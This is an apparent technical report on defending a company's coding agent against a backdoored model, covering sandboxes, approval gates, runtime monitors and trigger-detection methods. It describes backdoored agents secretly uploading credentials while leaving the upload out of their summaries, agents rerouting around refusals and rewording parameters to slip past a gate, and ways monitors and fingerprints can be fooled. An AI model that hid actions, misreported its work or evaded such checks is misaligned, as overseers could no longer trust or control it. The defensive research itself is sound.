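A simpler mistake led to three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access on, although the prompts stated that the models had none, and in six runs models compromised the systems of real organisations. The company should test the sandbox by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside it, and repeat the test whenever it changes the network.

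The model's environment should block all outgoing connections by default and allow only the few addresses the work requires. Blocking only a list of forbidden addresses is much weaker. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent used paste sites, file drops and an open proxy, and when one channel failed it switched to another.

If the list of approved addresses includes a public code-hosting site, it also includes any account the attacker has there. Odersky and colleagues cite a researcher who extracted user data through Anthropic's Files API, a service for uploading files. Where possible, the company should approve a particular account or repository instead of a whole site.

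### Keep private data away from the ways out

Some work requires both private data and an outside connection. Matsuoka recommends that no single run of an agent have unrestricted access to both. The company could let one agent read customers' bug reports without a network connection, and let another search the web for documentation without access to the reports.

A system divided into separate parts has to control what passes between them. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by combining three outputs. A 256-bit key would fit in eight such messages. A form with a few permitted values leaves much less room for hidden data than free text does.

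Odersky and colleagues built a stricter separation, called TACIT, for a model that may be fully cooperating with the attacker. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. Private files arrive in a sealed wrapper. A program can process the contents only with functions that have no access to files, the network or anything else outside, and the result stays sealed. A compiler checks these restrictions before the program runs. The user can read the contents, but the agent sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". If a language model has to read the contents, a separate, trusted model does it.

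The researchers tested two models on a project that contained secrets, while planted instructions or the user's own request pushed the models to reveal them. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Neither model had a known backdoor, but the compiler applies the same check to a program regardless of why the model wrote it.

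TACIT did little harm to performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

TACIT does not stop a model from producing wrong results, or from leaking a little information through the timing of its work. The compiler also cannot check what external commands do once they start. This is a large gap for the company because its agent spends much of the day running build and test commands, so the company would still need the sandbox.

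### Require approval for irreversible actions

When the agent asks to do something irreversible, such as deleting a production table or publishing a package, the approval prompt should show the exact command that the harness will run. A backdoored model could describe a deletion as routine cleanup, so the reviewer should not rely on the model's description.

Approval also depends on people reading what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

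Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative to human approval in commercial agents is a language model that approves actions, and users may have little or no control over it. If this were the same model the agent runs on, it would have the same backdoor.

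A sandbox can remove many approval prompts, since people do not need to approve commands that cannot reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. It also warns that this works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and that an "always allow" option silently widens what the user trusts.

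The approval prompts that remain have to cover the dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates approvers who become more likely to say yes with each prompt. Under a policy that required approval based only on amounts of money and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that needed no approval. The simulation relies on assumptions about approver fatigue, so the exact figures matter less than the source of the failures.

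In the same work, harmless tasks needed an average of 0.75 prompts each. If the company's agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and each prompt takes a minute to read properly, reading them all takes twelve and a half hours a day.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, even someone who reads an upload carefully before approving it may not know where its contents came from.

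### How a rule-based gate decides

A rule-based gate, which sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against fixed rules, can keep track of such facts. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the gate has to catch. An agent reads a maintenance guide with an instruction to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, a public entry that helps computers find a server. The value is the server's secret key, and whoever controls the domain can read it. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are each routine, but together they leak the key.

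AGATE makes its decisions without a language model. When a call would cross a boundary, for instance by sending data out of the workspace, the gate makes four checks:

1. It looks for authorisation, which can come only from the operator's settings or from a real approval recorded by the harness. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default lasts for 30 minutes and three uses, so a changed recipient needs a new one. A file that states "the user has approved this" grants nothing.
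2. It checks where the data came from. Whenever the agent reads something, the gate stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of it, together with the source. It compares the outgoing data with these fingerprints, and refuses the call if the operator's rules forbid data from that source to go to that destination.
3. It compares the call with six command patterns that it always refuses.
4. It checks limits on use and spending, and asks for a new approval if the agent repeats an action on the same target.

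If authorisation is missing, AGATE asks a person. If nobody is available, it refuses the call and saves it for review. In the DNS example, the operator may well have authorised the agent to update records, so catching the leak depends on the fingerprints.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated business tasks, with tools that recorded requests instead of carrying them out. In one task, a planted file claimed that the user had permanently approved certain refunds. When the operator had authorised no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund. Across 12 scenarios, it refused 11 calls for lack of authorisation under this setting, and five when the operator had authorised 22 tools. The researchers did not measure how much legitimate work the agent could finish under the stricter setting.

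Another task exposed a weakness in the fingerprints. The agent tried to permanently delete emails, and AGATE blocked the call because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and the deletion request went through.

The gate also refused eight actions across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of these refusals came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, which is hard to avoid in file processing. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tasks failed because of the refusals or what share of attacks AGATE prevents, so a company could not yet use these tests to estimate AGATE's benefit.

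*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a system that restricts an agent more as its risk score rises. The system calculates the score from warning signs, such as suspicious text on a web page, and their effect fades with time. At a low score, PRISM adds a warning to the model's prompt. At higher scores, it blocks high-risk tools, then stops the agent from starting helper agents. It also has fixed rules on commands, file paths, network addresses and outgoing text that looks like a password.

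Li tested PRISM on 80 hand-written cases. Judging by the percentages, the full system stopped 42 of 44 attacks and wrongly flagged 5 of 36 harmless cases. Without the component that enforces tool policy, it stopped only 24 attacks. The 18-attack difference matches the number of tool-misuse cases in the test, such as requests for forbidden tools, which the policy is designed to cover. The test therefore confirms that the rules work as written, but gives little evidence about attacks their author did not foresee.

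### Which guarantees survive a corrupted model

These gates mostly address malicious input to an uncompromised model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is either the user or someone who controls what the model reads. Li leaves poisoned models out of scope. Ji and Wu (2026) built a similar gate, SEAGENT, to defend against attacks written in natural language (*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*).

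*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) also studies malicious text, but it treats the model as untrusted and examines whether the software around it would execute a compromised output. The same question applies to a backdoored model. A guarantee still holds if it depends only on facts the model cannot change, such as a connection's destination or a real approval from the harness. SEAGENT's access rules should also hold if the model cannot control the attributes they check.

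| Constraint | What survives if the model is corrupted | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Protection of everything outside, unless the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox | Protection of files inside the sandbox |
| TACIT | The seal on private data | Correct results, control of external commands |
| PocketAgents | The fixed list of actions | The choice of target |
| AGATE | Operator permissions, exact approvals, usage limits | Fingerprint matching, because the model can reword or encode data |
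| PRISM | Fixed rules on tools and addresses | The warning in the prompt, and the risk score if the trigger looks harmless |
| Human approval | A decision based on the real command | A decision based on the model's explanation |

AGATE is designed to decode common formats before it matches fingerprints, but the tested version did not. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also choose an encoding the gate's designers never considered. PRISM has a similar problem with passwords that the model disguises before sending.

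A refusal may not end the attempt, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that agents are designed to look for another route when they are denied permission. In one AGATE deployment, the number of attack sequences that worked by reading data rose from three to eight after the researchers restricted the agent's ability to run commands. They did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase only suggests that attacks shifted to reading data. But it is consistent with Chu's (2026) argument in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control in one part of an agent system cannot detect an attack that goes through another.

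### Keep the rules and logs out of the agent's reach

None of these limits is reliable if the agent can edit it. A coding agent's settings are often in the project folder, where the agent regularly writes files. Matsuoka describes malware that spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026 and added a command to coding agents' settings so that the malware ran again whenever a session started.

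A backdoor that fires once could make a change that remains after the trigger is gone, and even after the company replaces the model. In the AgentWorm experiment, instructions in the agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

The company should store the rules outside the sandbox, or make them read-only from inside, and enforce this through the operating system as well as the gate, because the gate can miss commands. In AGATE's own tests, the gate refused an edit to a marker file, but its pattern rule failed to block a deletion command. When Zhang and colleagues tried to test whether an agent could reach AGATE's real settings, they used the wrong file path, so that question remains open.

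Logs need the same protection. In PRISM, each log entry contains a code that depends on the previous entry and a secret key, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and an agent with the key could rebuild the chain. The company should immediately copy each record to another machine that the agent cannot access. Casper and Mindermann add that logs can contain sensitive inputs, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

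### Blocked work and outdated rules

Strict limits stop some legitimate work. CaMeL is a system that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions. Matsuoka reports that it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test, with its security guarantee in place. Checks can also be slow. In Li's test of the full PRISM system, one case in twenty took more than about 15 seconds, mostly because a local language model was scanning suspicious text.

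Engineers who lose too much time to these checks will ask for exceptions or turn them off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

Rules also go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Suppose the company approves a supplier's web address for one project and forgets to remove it. If the supplier closes and its domain expires, anyone can register the domain and receive whatever the agent sends there.

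Li expects operators to keep reviewing their lists of commands, paths and addresses. Expiry dates make this easier because they close permissions that would otherwise stay open too long without anyone complaining. If a permission lapses while the agent still needs it, an engineer will soon report the problem.

### What the company's agent can still damage

Suppose the company applies all these limits. Each task runs in a disposable container with a copy of one repository and a database of invented records. The container can connect only to the company's package server and code server. The agent can propose changes, but only an engineer can accept them.

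When the name of the production database appears in some test output, the backdoor fires and the agent issues its command. The download fails, and the container holds no production keys to steal. The agent can still do damage in other ways:

- It can delete or corrupt its working copy. The company can restore the files from the code server, so it loses mainly time.
- It can leak source code through anything the company later publishes, such as documentation or an open-source package.
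- It can give engineers a false account of what it changed and why.
- It can write a build script that does harm later, on a machine with more access.
- It can put a security flaw in the code it is paid to write, and weaken the test that would have caught it.

The build script is dangerous because the sandbox limits what the agent can do, but not what its code can do once that code leaves the sandbox. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent proposed a code change to try to make the automated build system search for credentials, but rules on what that system could execute blocked the attempt. The company needs similar limits on its own build machines and should keep deployment keys off any machine that runs unreviewed code.

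Access rules do little against the security flaw, because a harmful edit to the login routine needs the same permission as a good one. An engineer still has to accept the change, but may be reviewing dozens a day and can tire just as someone approving commands can.

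## Check each action before it runs

An engineer with dozens of changes to review may read the agent's summary instead of the commands it ran. A backdoored agent's summary is no evidence of what it did, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found in *SilentCall* (2026). They put a backdoor into two small open-weight models that work as coding agents, training each in three ways. When the trigger, a 2026 date, appeared in the model's standing instructions, the agent made the tool call the user needed and added another that uploaded the machine's environment variables to an outside address. Environment variables are settings that programs read, and they often include passwords and keys.

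At the standard decoding setting, in which a model always picks the most likely next token, the six backdoored versions made the upload on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests. None of their replies mentioned it, and fewer than 0.4% did when the output was made much more random. The original model, shown the same upload and its result, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the backdoored models had learned to leave it out.

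Someone watching the tool calls could also miss an upload, because 95% to 97% of the uploads came alongside the legitimate call. People also grow careless about approvals, as described earlier, so software has to check every call.

### Safety benchmarks miss the backdoor

Companies often choose a model by its benchmark scores, but these are no evidence that it is free of backdoors either. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned with the same recipe. They used four benchmarks: TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), and XSTest (whether a model refuses harmless requests). The scores below are percentages for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column is for the version trained by fine-tuning alone.

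| Benchmark | Original model | Clean fine-tuned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The backdoored model's TruthfulQA score fell by more than 11 points, but the clean model's fell just as far, so fine-tuning caused the drop. On XSTest the backdoored model did better than the clean one. The gap on BBQ was larger, but it appeared at only one of the two model sizes and could be chance, since there was only one clean model for comparison.

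The benchmarks miss the backdoor because they average over ordinary questions, on which the backdoored model behaves like the clean one. If one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the backdoor ruined the answer, the score would fall by a tenth of a point, far less than ordinary fine-tuning can change it. Some of the cheaply made backdoored models in *ToxScreen* did have unusual TruthfulQA scores, so an unusual score is worth investigating, but a normal one doesn't rule out a backdoor.

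### How a two-stage monitor works

The upload has to leave the model as a tool call, and a runtime monitor can inspect it there. Pallakonda and colleagues built one around two questions. Is the call dangerous in itself? And does the user's request justify it? The call alone can answer the first, but the second needs the conversation. The monitor works in this order:

1. Before a call runs, a small classifier reads the tool's name and arguments and grades the call safe, warning or critical. The classifier has 66 million parameters and takes about 4 milliseconds.
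2. Calls graded safe or warning go ahead, and critical ones wait.
3. A language model, the judge, reads the conversation up to that point and the waiting call. It decides whether the call directly serves the user's request or is a proportionate step towards it.
4. The monitor blocks the call if the judge finds it unjustified, or if the judge's answer is garbled.

The classifier learned from 11,671 tool calls that a larger model had written and labelled. None contained the SilentCall payload. The critical grade covered known kinds of attack, such as stealing credentials or contacting an attacker's address.

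The researchers then tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands: 6,826 legitimate ones and 3,181 instances of the upload. They took the commands from the conversations they had written to train their models, not from live runs.

| Set-up | Payloads detected | False-positive rate | Calls sent to the judge | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | none | 4 ms |
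| Critical calls to Qwen3.5-2B (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Warning and critical calls to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Critical calls to gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical calls to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The classifier alone wrongly flagged 1,116 legitimate calls. Some flags were plain mistakes, such as one on a command that only lists the files a program has open. Other calls were sensitive, such as scheduling a recurring job or changing permissions on a shared drive, and only the conversation could show whether the user wanted them. The recommended judge cleared all but about 118 of the 1,116.

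The same judge alone would have flagged 7.4% of legitimate calls. The combined rate is lower because the monitor blocks a call only when both stages flag it. Sending warning-grade calls to the judge as well caught no additional payloads, since the classifier had already graded every payload critical, and it gave the judge more legitimate calls to flag by mistake.

The 42.9% figure overstates how often a company would need the judge, because almost a third of the test calls were attacks. In normal use nearly every call is legitimate, so about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would be around 200 milliseconds. Calls that go to the judge wait more than a second. For the company's agent, a false-positive rate of 1.73% still means about 1,700 wrongly blocked calls a day.

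### Why a judge that is too small loses detections

In this arrangement, the judge reviews only the calls that the classifier flags, and it can clear them. Adding a judge can therefore reduce false alarms but cannot raise the detection rate, and a poor judge lowers it by clearing harmful calls.

This happened with Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest judge, which cleared two payloads that the classifier alone would have blocked. In both cases the user happened to be asking about credentials for Amazon's storage service, so the wording of the malicious command matched the conversation. In one, the judge rated the upload a reasonable step and wrote that the command involved no credentials or outside address, although it involved both. In the other, it did not distinguish reading credentials on the machine from sending them elsewhere. The two larger judges blocked both payloads.

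The judge had only two misses in 3,181, but more are likely when the payload resembles the task, which is where the judge is weakest. An attacker who chooses the trigger can make this resemblance likely, for example by using a trigger that appears only when someone is already working on credentials. The small judge also had a lower false-positive rate than the recommended one, so a company that compared judges on false alarms alone would have picked the worse judge.

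The judge's settings also affect its accuracy. In an earlier trial, the researchers ran the judge at its software's default randomness, and detection was lower, at 73%, while false positives were higher, at 29%. They also warn against relying on a judge's reasons. Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked one call, but the reason it gave named a destination that was not in the call. Its reported confidence was 0 on one correct block and 0.95 on two others, so engineers could not use it to decide which alarms to read first.

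Like any automatic approver, the judge also needs to be a different model from the agent, because the conversation it reads may contain the trigger.

### One payload, tested 3,181 times

All 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, and only the surrounding conversations differed. The 100% detection rate therefore measures how consistently the monitor catches one command in different settings, not what share of different payloads it would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and give no margin of error for the figure.

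Their attempt to tune the classifier shows the problem. The classifier gives each call a probability of being critical, and every copy of the payload scored 0.9969. Raising the monitor's threshold to 0.99 cuts the classifier's false-positive rate from 16.35% to 5.0% and still catches every payload, but raising it to 0.999 misses them all. One legitimate call scored 0.9975, higher than any attack. The researchers did not adopt the 0.99 threshold because tuning it closely would fit it to a single example.

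The payload was also easy to catch in some respects, because the critical grade was written to cover attacks such as sending credentials to an outside address. The payload in the company's agent downloads a script and runs it, which is harder to catch because developers often install software that way. The judge would have a good chance of blocking it during a routine test run, but a worse chance if the engineer had asked the agent to install something.

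### Two further checks that need the weights

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested two ways to find the backdoor before deployment. The first is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, because at a high temperature the backdoor occasionally fires without its trigger. With ordinary prompts and a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models made the upload 2.1% to 4.1% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% at the standard temperature. The clean models never made the upload in 12,000 trials.

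The company could run this test on its download, but it would not know what to look for. The researchers searched the output for the upload's address, which they had chosen themselves. They suggest the classifier could recognise malicious calls instead, but did not test this on other payloads. If it had the same error rates as on shell commands, 1,000 prompts with one call each would produce 20 to 40 real payloads and roughly 160 false flags. The judge might clear most of the false flags, though output at such a high temperature is often poor, which could make the judge less accurate.

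The second check compares weights. A site that hosts models trains a clean model using the suspect model's training recipe, then measures how far each has moved from the original. The largest shift in any part of the network was 2.2 times as big in the backdoored version as in the clean one for the smaller model, and 1.46 times as big for the larger. When the clean and backdoored versions of the larger model had trained for the same number of steps, the ratio was 1.25, below the researchers' proposed warning level of 1.3. A company can't run this check without knowing how the publisher trained the model, and a dishonest publisher could misstate the recipe.

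### Compare the action with the agent's plan

Many agents write a short thought before each action, such as "I need to find the file". *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReAgent, a defence that checks at each step whether the action fits the thought before it. When the task is finished, ReAgent has the model infer the user's request from the thoughts alone, then compares this with the real request.

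The two checks are hard to evade together. If the payload appears only in the actions, they no longer match the thoughts. If it also appears in the thoughts, the reconstructed request will include something the user never asked for.

Unlike most systems of this kind, ReAgent has been tested on agents with backdoors in their weights. The researchers fine-tuned three models on poisoned data for each of three tasks, using one backdoor that changed only the agent's actions and another that also changed its thoughts. The ranges below cover all the combinations.

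| Task | Payload | Attack success rate with ReAgent | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operations | Deletes text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database work | Deletes rows from a table | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | Always buys one brand of sneakers | 10–48% | 12–24% |

Three older defences did much worse, with attack success rates between 46% and 99%. One of them reworded the user's request, which failed because the trigger was often a word the request needed, such as "update".

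In a later test with GPT-4o on file operations, the attack success rate fell to 12%, so stronger models may make better checkers. But even 12% is high for an agent that encounters its trigger every day. ReAgent also has trouble when the payload fits the request. For example, an agent told to buy sneakers can buy them without its thoughts or actions showing that it ignored every other brand.

The comparison with the user's request runs only after the task is complete, too late to stop a deletion. The step-by-step check can run earlier, but it is weaker on its own against backdoors that also change the model's thoughts.

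The more serious doubt is whether a backdoored model can reliably check its own work. ReAgent assumes it can, because the backdoor is supposed to leave the model's analytical abilities intact. The attacks in the tests came from earlier papers and were not designed to defeat such a check. An attacker who expected ReAgent could try to train the model to approve its payload. A company can avoid this by giving the thoughts and actions to a separate model, as the two-stage monitor does with the conversation.

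### Behavioural fingerprints of actions

The checks so far test whether an action is dangerous or fits the request. A monitor can also test whether the action is normal by comparing it with a behavioural fingerprint, a statistical record of how an agent usually does that kind of task: which tools it calls, with what arguments, in what order, and which addresses it contacts. The monitor builds the fingerprint from a calibration set, a collection of past runs that the company believes to be clean.

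There are many ways to score a departure from the fingerprint. For a quantity, a monitor can count standard deviations from the average. If bug fixes normally involve 12 file reads with a standard deviation of 4, a run with 30 reads is (30 − 12) / 4 = 4.5 standard deviations above average. For a choice of tool, address or next step, it can use rarity:

score = −log₁₀(share of past cases with this choice)

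A choice the agent made once in 10 cases scores 1, and a choice it made once in 1,000 cases scores 3. Suppose the calibration set contains 5,000 bug fixes. After a failed test, the agent reads a file 70% of the time, which scores about 0.15. It starts a download once in 5,000 times, which scores 3.7. If the download address is also new, the monitor can treat the new address as a one-in-5,001 event and add another 3.7, for a total of 7.4. This total is slightly too high, because rare downloads and new addresses tend to occur together.

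The company's network rules would block an unknown address anyway. A fingerprint is more useful for actions that the rules allow, such as reading forty configuration files during a task that usually needs two. But the score doesn't measure whether an unusual action is harmful, so it will also be high the first time an engineer asks for a new programming library.

*TraceAegis*, a system by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), learns the usual order and meaning of tool calls. In their example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments normally looks up the symptoms and analyses the patient's description before it recommends a department. If it recommends one first, the sequence fails a check on order. If it sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the sequence fails a check on meaning, even if the order is right.

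The researchers tested TraceAegis on agents for healthcare and company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. It achieved F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines the share of abnormal cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. TraceAegis also caught attacks by a technology company's security testers. However, it targets malicious instructions and tampered tools, and the tests did not include a model with a backdoor in its weights.

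*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) presents a detector for backdoors. It measures 51 features of a run, including timing, the order of steps, tool use and the amount of data going in and out. A standard classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of features indicate an attack. The data were 1,198 runs on six models, half normal and half malicious.

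A detector trained on one model was right 92.7% of the time on new runs of that model, but averaged 49.2% on the other models, no better than chance. Features such as delays between steps varied greatly between models, though some of this variation may reflect the providers' hardware rather than the models. When Sanna trained one detector on all six models and included the model that produced each run as an input, accuracy rose to 90.6%. A company that changes its model should therefore collect new runs before relying on the detector again.

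Sanna simulated these backdoors by putting malicious examples into the agent's instructions or replacing its tools with compromised versions, and did not cover altered weights. Sanna also confirmed by hand that each malicious run differed from normal by more than one standard deviation on at least two features, so the measured accuracy is higher than it would be against an attacker who takes care to act normally. The detector also needs examples of attacks to learn from, which the company doesn't have.

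SilentCall's backdoor was in the weights, and a monitor caught its tool calls. Sanna therefore goes too far in holding that such backdoors require inspecting the model instead of monitoring its behaviour. But nobody has yet shown that a fingerprint would catch SilentCall, which usually added one call to an otherwise normal run and so might hardly change the averages over the whole run. A record of destinations would be more likely to catch it, because the upload went to an address that no legitimate task used.

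Even that record fails if the calibration runs include the backdoor's behavior. SilentCall's backdoor fired on almost every request once the date reached 2026, so a company that started recording in January 2026 would have recorded the upload as normal. Companies should compare their calibration runs with older ones, or with a different model's runs on the same tasks.

Monitors could also look for statistical signs in the model's text, but long tasks make this harder. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) warns that planning, retrieved documents and tool results may dilute the signs that earlier defences relied on, and calls for defences that follow an agent over many steps.

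### What general guardrails inspect

A company can also install a ready-made guardrail, but most of these target other attacks. *LlamaFirewall*, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) released at Meta, is open source and in use there. It has three main parts:

- PromptGuard 2 looks for jailbreaks in incoming text.
- Agent Alignment Checks reads the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it from the user's goal. The developers call it experimental.
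- CodeShield scans the code that an agent writes for insecure patterns.

According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.7% on the AgentDojo prompt-injection test, but this is poor evidence that it would stop a backdoor. When the trigger is an ordinary server name, there is no planted instruction for PromptGuard 2 to find. The reasoning check could detect a payload that appears in the agent's thoughts, but a backdoor can change the action without changing the thoughts.

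GuardAgent, by Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), checks an agent's logged actions against rules that the operator writes in plain language. A language model turns the rules into a plan and then into code, and the code allows or blocks the action. In one example, an administrator asks a hospital's agent for a patient's laboratory results. The rules bar administrators from that database, so GuardAgent blocks the request.

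GuardAgent made the right decision in more than 98% of cases on a test of access to medical records, and in more than 83% on a test of website rules, such as requiring a driving licence to rent a car. Neither test involved a backdoor. Like the rule-based gates described earlier, GuardAgent should still stop a backdoored agent from breaking a written rule, but not from taking a harmful action that no rule forbids.

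*AgentWall* (2026) similarly distinguishes guardrails that mainly filter a model's text from its own approach, which intercepts file operations and shell commands before they reach the machine. Text filters can't catch a backdoor like SilentCall's, because the text contains nothing to filter.

Guardrails have performed poorly in tests on backdoored agents. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues trained backdoors into agents for customer service and web browsing. The agents leaked confidential user information in over 80% of triggered tasks, and four guardrail models failed to prevent the leaks. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zhang and Pei, in which agents leaked data through calls disguised as document searches. Two common guardrails, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop the calls.

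The difference between these failures and SilentCall's 100% probably comes from the payloads. SilentCall sent a machine's settings to an unknown address, which looks suspicious on its own. Boisvert and colleagues used the kinds of outgoing call that business agents make routinely, and they note that an action's harm is often apparent only in context. No one has run the same monitor on both kinds of payload, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, monitors should catch crude payloads reliably and well-disguised ones much less often.

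| System | What it inspects | Test on backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| SilentCall's monitor | Each tool call, and the conversation for critical ones | One payload, in 3,181 conversations |
| ReAgent | Thoughts, actions and the user's request | Agents with backdoors in their weights |
| TraceAegis | Order and meaning of tool calls | None |
| Sanna's detector | 51 features of a whole run | Simulated backdoors only |
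| LlamaFirewall | Incoming text, reasoning and code | None in Meta's description |
| GuardAgent | Requests and logged actions, against written rules | None |

None of the checks on commands would catch the flawed login routine described earlier. Of these systems, only CodeShield examines the code itself. It can find known insecure patterns whether the agent wrote them by accident or because of a backdoor. But a flaw in the program's logic, such as a login check that accepts one particular user without a password, may not match any known pattern.

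## Check the text going in and coming out

A security flaw in code is only text until someone runs the code, and biased advice or abuse never becomes a command. To catch these payloads, a monitor has to examine the text itself. It can check the model's input for a trigger, which researchers tried first, or its output for a payload.

### Answers that stay the same

Many early backdoors had a trigger that overrode everything else in the input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect them. In its example, a model that reads handwritten digits answers 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. STRIP lays other digits over the incoming image, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the answers varied. When the 8 had the square in its corner, the model answered 7 every time.

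STRIP's score is the average entropy of the model's answers over N blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to digit i on blend n. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty. It is 1 when the model is split evenly between two digits and about 0.08 when the model is 99% sure of one of them. If the average entropy is very low, the model stays confident whatever is laid over the image, so STRIP flags the input.

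The defender needs only clean images to choose the threshold, for example one that flags 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of the images with the square and none in four other tests, which used different triggers and sets of images. With ten blends, the check added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took about 5.

For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words. A spam filter with a backdoor might let through any email containing "cf". The email "Claim your free prize cf today" would still get through if "free" became "slow" and "prize" became "table", because "cf" is still there. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that one such backdoor fired on 99.6% of inputs made of random words plus the trigger. Their method needs only one extra run, where STRIP needs many. It tunes a rare word so that adding it noticeably lowers the model's confidence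 on clean text but has little effect on triggered text.

STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only in some contexts. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that fired on 98% of triggered pictures from seven classes, including airplanes and dogs, but on fewer than 20% of triggered ships and trucks. Blending changes what a picture shows, so it can stop such a backdoor from firing and make the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. The researchers concluded that STRIP seems ineffective here unless the defender already has triggered examples. The same problem can arise with text. If a backdoor fires only when a database's name appears after a failed test, replacing random words may remove the failed test and stop the backdoor from firing.

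STRIP also assumes that the model chooses from a short list of answers. But a language model writes different text when someone rewords a request, and a payload such as insecure code also varies with the request.

### Words that make a sentence improbable

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, deletes suspicious words instead of rejecting the whole input. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of m tokens,

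perplexity = P(w₁ … wₘ)^(−1/m)

ONION calculates the perplexity p₀ of the full sentence, then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is p₀ − pᵢ (*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, 2025). A small model is enough; *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

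Suppose the sentence "The plot was cf slow and predictable" has a perplexity of 420, which falls to 90 without "cf" and rises to 435 without "slow". The score is 330 for "cf" and −15 for "slow", so ONION deletes "cf" and keeps "slow".

This works only if the trigger makes the sentence less fluent, as Wei, Meng and colleagues point out in *LMSanitator*. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested ONION on backdoored versions of Llama 2 that judged whether film reviews were positive. They also tried rewording each review by translating it into Chinese and back. The table gives attack success rates.

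| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word such as "cf" | 99% | 41% | 29% |
| The sentence "I watched this 3D movie" | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| Biblical style | 69% | 72% | 31% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 96% | 34% |

Every word in "I watched this 3D movie" fits the sentence, so no single deletion makes it much more fluent. A review in Biblical style has no trigger word to delete. ONION also removed words that the model needed, and accuracy fell from about 97% to 88–90% on clean reviews and from about 97% to 67–76% on question classification.

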